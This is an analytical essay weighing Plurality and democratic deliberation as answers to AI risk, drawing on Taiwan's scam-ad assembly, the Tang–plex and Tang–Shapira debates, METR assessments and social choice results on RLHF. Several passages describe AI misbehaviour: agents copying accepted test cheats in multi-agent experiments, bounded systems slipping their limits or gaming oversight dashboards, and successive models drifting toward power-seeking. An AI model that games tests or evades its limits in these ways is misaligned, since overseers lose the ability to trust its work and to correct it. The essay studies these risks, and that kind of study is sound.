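# Critiques of Plurality and Democratic Input as a Response to AI Risk

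## What Plurality proposes to do about AI risk

Plurality is a political philosophy of technology which holds that digital tools should help people with different views and loyalties cooperate, without merging them into one group or setting a central authority over them. Its main authors are the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister. In their 2024 book, *Plurality*, they look for a path between techno-libertarianism and centralised control of AI. They wrote the book in the open with a community of volunteers and released it into the public domain. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, runs experiments in the same spirit, many of them on how the public could steer AI.

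Weyl, Tang and CIP also present this programme as an answer to AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause society-wide damage, up to human extinction. Weyl and Tang start from power and how well societies coordinate, whereas researchers who worry about extinction usually start from the technical question of how to make a very capable system do what its developers intend.

### The diagnosis

Weyl and Tang sort possible futures into three paths, which Buterin (2024), a contributor to the book and the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, summarizes in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*. In his summary, technocracy is rule by AI and a small elite, who produce abundance, give everyone a share and ignore ordinary people's political views. Corporate libertarianism puts property and contract first, trusts great founders to build what matters, and protects the individual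 mainly through the right to leave. Digital democracy, the path Weyl and Tang recommend, uses the internet to gather far richer input from far more people than an election can. Weyl expects technocracy to lead to authoritarianism, libertarianism to conflict, and the old kind of democracy to stagnation. The categories are loose, since Buterin's examples of technocracy range from the Chinese Communist Party to the basic-income advocacy of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

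*A Widening Gulf*, the chapter of *Plurality* that sets out the problem, argues that technology threatens free societies in two opposite ways. It says AI concentrates surveillance and decisions in the hands of governments and small groups of engineers, while social media and cryptocurrencies pull people apart. The chapter lists misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, under the second threat, alongside bioweapons and climate change, reasoning that a fragmented society cannot make sense of such dangers or act on them together. It therefore treats AI catastrophe as a failure of collective action, and most of the book's remedy follows from that.

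Weyl had been making the argument about concentrated power for years. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published an essay in *Wired*, "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology". It argued that "AI" names a goal people chose, which is for a small technical elite to build systems that become autonomous and replace human beings, and that similar algorithms could instead serve as tools that make people more capable. "How AI Fails Us" (2021), which Weyl wrote with Siddarth, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political philosopher Danielle Allen and others, turned this into advice for researchers and funders to stop pursuing a centralised general intelligence and back systems that extend human cooperation, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy as models. The paper called the pursuit of general intelligence both unproductive and dangerous. The claim that it was unproductive has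 aged badly, but the worry about concentrated power has not, since it never depended on AI being weak.

On the podcast Doom Debates, whose host Liron Shapira regards extinction from superintelligent AI as an imminent danger, Tang also said that Plurality opposes any system that pushes one number up at all costs. Social media feeds optimised for engagement are a familiar example. The problem is Goodhart's law: once people optimise for a measure, it stops tracking what they cared about. Tang applies this to language models too. A developer can write humane values into a model's founding document, but the model could still interpret the text perversely and preserve nothing it was meant to protect.

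CIP's founding paper describes a "transformative technology trilemma" between progress, participation and safety. Capitalist acceleration gives up safety, authoritarian technocracy gives up participation, and shared stagnation gives up progress. These closely resemble the failures Weyl fears. CIP proposes to escape the trilemma by improving how societies make collective decisions, so that they can include more people and stay safe while still making progress. The trilemma itself doesn't show that this is possible. The proposal is an empirical bet, and the main evidence for it is Taiwan.

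Tang takes the danger of AI seriously. Tang was among the first to sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and stood by it when Shapira asked. Tang also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. Asked for a probability of doom, Tang answered "Not a Number", arguing that nobody can yet inspect today's models well enough to calculate one. Shapira found that evasive, and it is somewhat odd to sign an extinction warning while refusing to say that the chance exceeds one per cent. Still, Tang's disagreement with the people most afraid of AI is about remedies.

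### Horizontal alignment and bounded AI

Tang divides the alignment problem in two. Vertical alignment means making a single AI system do what its principals, the people it works for, intend. Horizontal alignment means keeping a whole society of AI systems and people from falling into conflict, which could happen even if every system did what its own principals intended. In a mild example from Tang, four members of a family each plan a holiday with a flattering AI assistant and end up taking four separate trips. Tang offers Plurality mainly as an answer to the horizontal problem.

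The most developed version is the 6-Pack of Care, a 2025 project by Tang and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. It applies care ethics, which puts relationships and responsiveness ahead of maximising outcomes, to groups of interacting AI systems. In the project's plain-language version, the six principles are to listen to people, keep promises, check the process, check the results, look for solutions in which everyone wins, and keep things as local as possible. Tang insists that the principles work only as a set.

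Locality leads Tang to propose bounded AI. Tang borrows the Japanese word *kami*, a local spirit, for an AI steward that serves one community with a limited scope, budget and purpose. A river's steward, for example, has no mandate over the forest. Where their concerns overlap, stewards coordinate through shared rules, with no permanent superior. Tang's working example is a Taiwanese system that scans online advertisements for scams. People report new tricks, and the AI recognises repeats, asks the celebrity in the picture whether the advertisement is genuine, and triggers its removal. This example doesn't settle the much harder question of whether such stewards would stay bounded alongside more ambitious systems.

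### The Taiwan assembly

An alignment assembly is a structured public deliberation, usually online, that produces recommendations on AI. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined CIP's programme of assemblies in May 2023, and the other partners included Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the ministry's *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*. Tang most often cites the assembly held in March 2024.

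Tang told Shapira that in 2024, deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, kept appearing on Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan. The videos showed him recommending investments, and victims lost millions. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what to do, and thousands of people volunteered. Participants met in 45 video rooms of ten, and an idea could leave a room only if it persuaded the other nine people. Language models then combined the best ideas. One room wanted platforms to label every advertisement a probable scam until somebody signed for it digitally. Another idea was to slow an uncooperative platform's traffic by one per cent a day. At least 85% agreed on the core proposals, and the rest found them acceptable. Tang said that the law passed by July and that throughout 2025 there were "no deepfake ads anymore" on either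 platform in Taiwan.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' official results, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, confirm some of this. The ministry sent 200,000 texts and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under one per cent. On 23 March 2024, 447 people took part in 44 groups. Organisers selected them to match the population by sex, age and region, but they were not representative in education, as about 88% had at least a college degree.

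The subject was also wider than scams. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four set topics, all about how large platforms should handle false information and whether they or the government should take the lead. The format was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. Software facilitated the discussions by keeping time, assigning turns, encouraging quiet people to speak and transcribing what was said. Tang has compared this software to "a glorified chess clock" and credits AI with producing a report on the same day.

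The ministry's account includes neither the persuade-the-room rule nor a vote on a bundle of options. In that account, each group chose two questions to put to the experts. The figures near 85% come from separate survey questions about options that the organisers had drafted beforehand. The ministry counted a score of six or more out of ten as agreement. The "before" column here was calculated from the changes it reported.

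| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| AI systems that breach standards should stop running until review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

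Agreement fell on all of these items. People who have heard the objections should become more careful, so this doesn't count against the method, and the sharp drop on algorithm disclosure suggests that participants were really thinking. But falling agreement is different from strangers converging on a shared plan. In the top two rows, 85.3% want platforms to bear primary responsibility and 86.2% want the government to, so at least 71% of participants agreed with both. The survey never made them choose. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports the 85% as support for stronger self-regulation by platforms, which is close to the opposite of the law that followed.

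### From assembly to law, and from law to results

The dates broadly fit Tang's account. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reports that the cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, with heavy fines and even suspension of service for platforms that failed to help. The act took effect on 31 July (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). Tang has also said that it became law only two months after the assembly, but that timing applies to the draft, not the law. The act's duties include verifying the identity of advertisers and their sponsors (Taipei Times, 2025).

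It is harder to say how much the assembly caused. A Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), found that Taiwan had already passed a law in 2023 ordering platforms to verify people who advertise financial products. Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators, who extended the demand to all advertisers. The central idea was therefore already law before the assembly's text messages went out. In April 2024 Tang presented the assembly's conclusions to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang picks three requests for discussion: labels and sources for AI output, suspension of accounts that keep posting deceptive content, and marks that show where AI images came from. Advertiser verification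 was not among them. The ministry linked the assembly to the draft act, but mostly by observing that the two were consistent. The assembly seems to have given public backing to a tougher version of something the government was already doing.

The advertisements seem to have become much rarer, though they did not vanish. The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation by 94%. Tang, in a more careful version of the claim, says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% and that the problem is "all but solved". These are the government's own figures. In Meta's internal tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it. The figures are not directly comparable, because the ministry counted particular kinds of scam after a year of several measures, but the gap is large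 enough to justify caution about crediting verification with the whole fall.

Newer figures show that scammers have not given up, which rules out the strong claim. In September 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026) puts the count for 2026 alone at over 3.1 million, a faster monthly rate than in the earlier period. Removals reflect both attempts and enforcement, and they don't measure how many people saw the advertisements, so a rising count could even be good news. In August 2026 the government fined Meta twice, NT$5 million each time. One fine concerned the duty to disclose advertisements that contain AI-generated or deepfake images of people, according to *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*, a report by the Taiwanese television channel 三立新聞網.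 Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported links within the 24-hour limit.

Other anti-fraud measures were in place at the same time. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, reports that losses from online scams in Taiwan fell by 50% in the first year of a wider initiative that also used AI detection tools and a public reporting platform. Part of the improvement also came from shifting harm to other countries. Meta's staff found that when verification blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, the company's systems showed the same advertisements more often to users elsewhere. This is an awkward result for a programme that aims to keep many communities and many AI systems from harming one another.

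### Three claims that critics attack

Arguments about Plurality often combine claims that need different evidence. The boldest claim is that Plurality helps prevent catastrophe. Tang argued to Shapira that better coordination is politically worthwhile because it reduces polarisation and steadies economic policy, and that it lowers the risk of extinction as a by-product. The case of scam advertisements hardly tests this, because officials could watch the damage, tighten the rules and try again, and the company they were regulating had profits to lose.

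A second claim is that deliberation finds a public will that is more coherent than a collection of survey answers. Tang hopes communities can blend their wishes into a shared one over time, and looks for statements that win support from opposed sides. The Taiwan results show broad agreement on general statements, but they reveal much less about what people would choose when two popular proposals conflict.

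Taiwan's experience seems to support best the claim that participation shifts power, because a law followed the public consultation and Meta obeyed it. But the ministry set the topics, and Tang chose which conclusions to put to the companies. Meta complied when its staff calculated that the fines, $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, would exceed its total profits in Taiwan. An AI company that consults the public about its own models usually faces no such penalty for ignoring the participants.

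## Whether it would stop a misaligned or runaway AI

The basic objection to Plurality as an answer to AI risk is that public input helps only with choosing an AI system's aims. Even if an alignment assembly worked perfectly, and a representative public agreed in detail on how the system should behave, the developer would still have to build a system that pursues those aims, even once it is more capable than the people checking it. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. A misaligned AI isn't pursuing the aims its developers intended, so choosing those aims democratically makes little difference.

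Tang largely accepts this. When a reader objected that the 6-Pack of Care leaves the core problem unsolved, Tang answered that it deals with horizontal alignment and complements technical work on making each agent loyal. This division of labour is reasonable, but it assumes a solution to the problem that most worries people like Shapira.

Tang also claims, more ambitiously, that good governance gives societies leverage even when the technical work is imperfect. People can see, contest and reverse failures, and engineers can limit what a system can do without knowing its motives. If this is right, Plurality offers some protection against misaligned AI. That protection depends on the limits holding and on failures developing slowly enough for people to reverse them.

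### Would bounded AI stay bounded?

In 2025, Tang discussed this question with an AI safety researcher who writes as plex. Tang's plan is to practise on today's systems, use them to improve how communities coordinate, and then have those communities build bounded AI systems called *kami*. Plex liked every step except the last, arguing that in a world with many very capable AI systems, unbounded systems would outcompete bounded ones and humans would end up with no influence over what happens to them.

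The argument assumes that capable systems drift towards open-ended goals. Clearer thinking and more influence help with almost any aim, so a system with some control over its own development has a reason to acquire more of both, even if nobody designed it to be ambitious. Drift can also happen across generations. A model that helps to build its successor may leave out something that made the earlier model safe, and a few generations later a model could be seeking power in the background.

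Tang relies on engineers to keep AI systems bounded, through caps on resources, expiry dates, pacts against expansion and a rule that any change of scope needs fresh democratic approval. In cancer research, one kami might simulate proteins while another shared knowledge between laboratories, and neither would have the goal of curing cancer. This probably helps, since a system with a narrow task has less to gain from power. But the limits work only if the system can't get round them or persuade the community to lift them, and ensuring that is still a problem of vertical alignment.

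Plex's next premise is that competition rewards whoever loosens the limits on AI. Many people would like to tell an AI to build them a billion-dollar company and leave it to work out how. Tang replied that steerable, bounded systems could offer better returns, and that once everyone knew this, investors would shun unbounded ones as they would now shun a manufacturer of Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Plex thought unbounded systems would be more profitable, and pointed out that Freon had decent substitutes and cost little to give up.

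Tang gave a good answer to that, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out Freon and similar chemicals. The treaty set its deadline before the alternatives were commercially viable at scale, which forced companies to develop them. On this view, governments don't have to wait for bounded AI to become profitable, because regulation can make it profitable. Plex conceded that societies can restrict mildly profitable things, but knew of no case where they had held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. Cheating on boundedness might also give a company or state a system that helps it escape enforcement altogether, whereas a company that cheated on Freon got cheaper refrigerators and was just as easy to prosecute.

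Cheating would also be hard to catch. Plex's third premise is that boundedness is a matter of degree, and that detecting how far somebody has moved along the scale is much harder than concealing it. No single step has to look like a violation. People hand over one decision after another because it is convenient and helps them win, and a few years later they have little influence left. Tang proposed local and regional public dashboards that would show what people want so clearly that nobody could miss an AI system departing from it. One measure would be "polarization per minute".

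Plex thought dashboards might keep AI safe up to a considerably higher level of capability, though this might add little calendar time if capability was growing exponentially. Eventually the systems would learn to satisfy the metrics while people's real situation got worse. Tang raises this same Goodhart problem against social media, and it seems to apply equally to Tang's dashboards. Tang defended them by arguing that moral questions are far easier to settle within one community than for everybody at once, so local measures can be better. Plex found this plausible but worried about harms that look fine within each community and are visible only from a wider view.

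The last premise is that nobody at the top punishes defectors. Plex illustrated it with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds look after humans and would unite against any Mind that turned on them. Without that shared commitment, the Minds that devote the fewest resources to humans would slowly outcompete the rest. If a rule required every Mind to keep some humans, the Minds would just do so in whatever way used the fewest resources.

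Tang agreed with this, a significant concession because the kami are supposed to coordinate without any permanent superior. Tang's proposed solution is d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies ahead of offensive ones. If defending takes fewer resources than attacking, a bounded community can survive next to an ambitious one without anyone policing the world. Until then, Tang would establish the norm among well-defended communities and rely on the larger powers to enforce it on everyone else.

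This reply is coherent, but it rests on a guess that technology will favour defence. Software may one day do so, since programmers can already prove that some code is free of certain flaws. Whether defence can win in biology is much less clear. Tang also told Doom Debates that a period in which offence dominates is inevitable and that societies should prepare to get through it, but that period might be long enough for a misaligned AI to succeed.

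Tang said that if the next step towards more powerful AI proved impossible to take safely, a well-coordinated humanity would not take it. Plex called that a win, though a very ambitious one, and ended up endorsing Tang's work as among the most useful in the field, particularly for helping humanity work out what future it wants and for helping alignment researchers, who often can't agree on what the problem is, understand one another. Plex still expected that a good outcome would need a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability, developed before strong AI agents exist.

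### Small fires and short timelines

Tang's debate with Liron Shapira at the end of 2025 was mostly about time. Tang accepted a surprising amount of Shapira's picture, including "foom", slang for an AI improving itself so fast that humans can't keep up. Shapira described each version of Anthropic's model Claude building the next until a new one appeared every week, and Tang found this plausible. Tang also agreed that the ideal program, running in a data centre, could design machines that could destroy the world if somebody told it to. Tang identified as "a foomer bloomer", as opposed to a doomer.

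Tang refuses to give a probability of doom, reasoning that risk is capability divided by visibility, and that the calculation breaks down for transformers, the design behind today's language models, because their visibility is close to zero. Taken literally, however, a denominator close to zero makes the risk enormous. Tang was also willing to estimate the chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity by 2100, putting it at roughly 50%, on the grounds that the ways it could start are better understood.

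Tang is hopeful because of an expectation that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in large ones. In Tang's metaphor, small fires teach societies to handle big ones. Taiwan suffered badly from SARS in 2003, started work on its response system straight afterwards, and reported only seven deaths from COVID in 2020. Shapira said he would be fairly optimistic too if humanity had a century of trial and error ahead of it, but he objected that a fast takeoff allows very few tries. Taiwan had seventeen years between its two epidemics, and the second virus was not redesigning itself during that time, as an AI might.

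As a second line of defence, Tang proposed replacing the transformer with an architecture that people can inspect. Tang said that older recurrent networks were easier to inspect, and that newer designs such as Manifest AI's Power Retention have a similarly compact memory and can be made by retraining an existing transformer. Citing a public bet, Tang put the chance of building state-of-the-art models without transformer attention within two years at around fifty-fifty. However, that bet is about performance. A smaller memory is easier to record and compare, but engineers would still have to work out what its contents meant.

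Towards the end of the debate, Tang conceded that "we're certainly doomed" if better designs exist and humanity still fails to switch, perhaps because it is too polarised to agree on anything. Tang said it was unclear how likely that is. But anyone who believes this should think doom at least as likely as a failure to switch, and the chance of that is surely above the one per cent that Tang had earlier declined to affirm.

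Shapira's favourite policy is an off switch, built into AI chips, that the leading countries could vote to use. Tang thought this defensible but politically improbable, like asking the world in the early days of ozone science to prepare a stop button for refrigeration. Tang would rather measure the danger, fund alternatives, and let societies practise on small red lines before they attempt treaties. This may well be right as political judgement, but it is uncomfortable because stopping in time was one of Tang's main answers to plex, and somebody has to build the means of stopping before they are needed.

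METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has published some evidence on the time available. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

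Twice the pace of progress is still much slower than a new generation every week, so the estimate doesn't confirm Shapira's scenario. But it would make learning from small fires harder. Taiwan took about four months to get from its assembly to a law on scam advertisements, a problem its officials had been working on since at least 2023. If laws keep taking as long as they do now, each will have to deal with about twice as much technological change as before. Tang proposes to "peg the take-off to the governance", but that requires somebody to slow the takeoff, which is another form of Shapira's off switch.

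The assessment also gives some reason to doubt that visibility will settle the argument. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A more transparent architecture would not remove such commercial reasons for secrecy. Much of the most informative evidence also had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

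In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If experts with that much access can't say for certain whether the threshold has been crossed, the public will struggle to tell from a dashboard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

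### When a small lead becomes a large one

A world of many balanced communities could also fail without any misaligned AI, if one player outgrows the others. Buterin, who is sympathetic to Plurality, raises this problem. When everyone grows exponentially, the leader stays ahead by the same proportion, but when growth is faster than exponential, small differences become large and one player naturally overtakes the rest.

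Buterin makes the argument in words, but a small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Let *x* be a player's power, and compare a follower who starts at 1 with a leader who starts at 1.1. If *dx/dt = x*, so that power grows in proportion to itself, the ratio between them stays at 1.1 for ever. If *dx/dt = x²*, a player who starts at *x₀* has *x₀/(1 − x₀t)* at time *t*, which gives:

| Time | Follower | Leader | Ratio |
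|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

The leader's power becomes infinite at about *t* = 0.91, when the follower's has reached only 11. Nothing real grows to infinity, so the equation must fail at some point, but it shows how the two players can look nearly equal for most of the period, with almost all of the gap opening at the end. Anyone watching the ratio for a clear warning would get it very late.

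Buterin told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a sudden jump would be even worse. He argued that whoever first made a great leap, such as finding a way to multiply computing power by a hundred, could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same reasoning to states, and argues that the leading country in AI might gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

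Buterin answers that Plurality has tools for this. Those who build something very powerful would own only part of it, and democratic mechanisms would direct money to public goods, so that growth for civilisation as a whole need not increase inequality. One such mechanism is quadratic funding, which he invented with Weyl and the economist Zoë Hitzig. It tops up donations from a common pool, favouring projects with many small donors.

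Rules that make a leader share could work among players subject to the same law, but it is much harder to see who would impose them on a leader that was pulling away. Meta obeyed Taiwan because the fines threatened to exceed its profits there, and such fines would not deter a company whose resources had just multiplied elevenfold. If the leader is a country, no court can make it share. The rules would therefore have to take effect early, while the lead still looked harmless and the case for them was weakest.

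Buterin says that even two colluding participants can extract unlimited money from the original version of quadratic funding. In his improved version, an attacker's takings still grow with the square of the number of accounts they control, which is worrying when an AI developer can run thousands of agents at once. His more recent proposal is adversarial interoperability, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. The term usually means connecting rival products to a dominant company's system without its permission. Not needing permission is an advantage, but the approach can't reach a model that the company keeps for internal use.

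### How groups of agents behave

Recent experiments offer some evidence on whether a society of AI agents tends towards good or bad conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. The only way to pass was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

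The rule and the model were the same in both situations, so a developer who tested the agents one at a time would have missed most of the problem. This is good evidence for Tang's view that groups of agents need attention in their own right. The result also counts against Tang's hope that a society of agents would select for sociable behaviour. Vaid's teams were not designed on Tang's principles, but nothing in them encouraged honesty by default. One sentence telling lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests was enough to raise cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

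Openness had mixed effects. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record then cheated themselves. Shared records are central to Tang's approach, but here they spread the cheat even though they also showed that it had been rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked much better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and a second to 2. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, cheating reached 30% after several rounds when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they spoke up. An honest minority can apparently prevent much of the cheating, but when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

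The most awkward result for a purely horizontal approach is that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, the group's best protection came from work on the individual model. The results are weak evidence about particular companies, since Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI rival. They also all concern cheating on one kind of programming task, usually after the experimenter had planted the first cheat, which is very different from agents seizing power.

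Similar things have happened outside this experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading through groups of agents, but says the strength of the effect is still unclear because the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports false proofs spreading through a shared library among a group of research agents. According to the technology site tbreak, about a quarter of those agents acted as whistleblowers, but they had no enforcement tools and could not stop the spread.

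## Whether many people's preferences can be combined

Even if engineers could make an AI system pursue whatever aims the public gave it, the public would still have to settle on those aims. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, contains famous proofs that this process can fail. A critic could conclude that there is no public will about AI for an assembly to find.

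### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Imagine that a user asks a chatbot about a disputed political question. It could give a balanced account (B), decline to answer (D) or take a side (E, for endorse). Three equally large groups rank these options differently:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D | E |
| 2 | D | E | B |
| 3 | E | B | D |

Two-thirds of people prefer B to D, two-thirds prefer D to E, and two-thirds prefer E to B. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever the developer chooses, two-thirds of the public would prefer a particular alternative. Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because the order determines the result. If D faces E first and the winner faces B, B wins, but if B faces D first and the winner faces E, E wins.

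In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule could avoid such problems. He wanted it to meet four conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete collective ranking with no cycles.
- If everybody prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how individuals order those two, whatever they think of other options.

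Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a related result for judgments in 2002. Suppose Ann thinks that a question is disputed and that chatbots should decline disputed questions. Bob accepts only the first claim, and Carol accepts only the second. A majority then accepts each claim, yet two of the three reject the conclusion that the chatbot should decline the question.

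The usual way out of Arrow's theorem is to give up the last condition, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. This allows many reasonable voting rules, but they can disagree. In their example, 23 people rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
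| 4 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

In this example, whoever chooses the voting rule decides the winner. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle and elects B.

### The voting rule inside AI training

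AI companies already combine many people's preferences when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the developer pools comparisons from people who disagree, standard RLHF ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule.

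*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), sets out the proof. Training adjusts each response's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates, which are the Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score, so real training only approximates this result.

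Under Borda, an option can lose even when a majority ranks it first. If three people rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, B beats A by 7 points to 6. Without C, A would have won. Everyone ranks C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the sample can affect what the chatbot learns. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, A wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4.

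A comparison also doesn't record how much somebody cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, the American aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, and the students who need the money lose out badly.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how bad this can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers response *x* to response *y* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where β measures how reliably people choose what they like better. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a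 distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in pairwise votes, achieves exactly this bound. Borda's distortion is at most the square of it. The formulas give these values:

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
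|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable choices make things worse because a perfectly reliable choice shows only which response someone prefers, while occasional mistakes also give some information about how close the decision was. In the worst case, a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one response and nothing from the rest, while a large majority gets a tiny benefit from every response except that one. Gölz and colleagues choose the sizes of the two groups so that every comparison splits 50-50, so no method can tell which response the minority benefits from.

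Developers also usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Under that constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much utility today's chatbots lose, but the choice of method matters even to a developer who only wants to please users on average.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) draws the broader conclusion that democratic RLHF cannot align one AI with everybody. Besides Arrow's theorem, Mishra relies on the economist Amartya Sen's proof that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people decide their own private matters. Neither theorem supports so broad a conclusion, because both show only that a rule fails for *some* combinations of preferences. Sen's conflict arises when people have strong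 views about each other's private business, and a developer could reasonably ignore those views.

### Deliberation and quadratic voting

Deliberation can make cycles rarer without making people agree. Majority cycles disappear if everyone places the options on the same line, such as from declining through balance to taking a side, and likes options less the further they are from their favourite. Group 2 in the chatbot example breaks this pattern by ranking the middle option last. If discussion persuaded its members that balance was better than taking a side, B would beat both alternatives, even though each group still had a different favourite.

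List and the political scientists Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in 2013 with data from deliberative polls. Participants' rankings came closer to fitting a single line after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues. That is more encouraging for questions about AI behaviour that most people have never considered than for those they already fight about. Taiwan's assembly used the same format, but its survey didn't ask people to rank rival proposals, so it can't show whether their preferences formed a cycle. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that an apparent consensus may hide the exclusion of people who would have objected.

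Quadratic voting, which Weyl helped to develop, is meant to supply the missing information about how strongly people hold their preferences. Voters get a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on an issue costs *n*² credits, so people spend heavily only on what matters most to them. The students in the Pell Grant example could then outvote a larger but nearly indifferent group.

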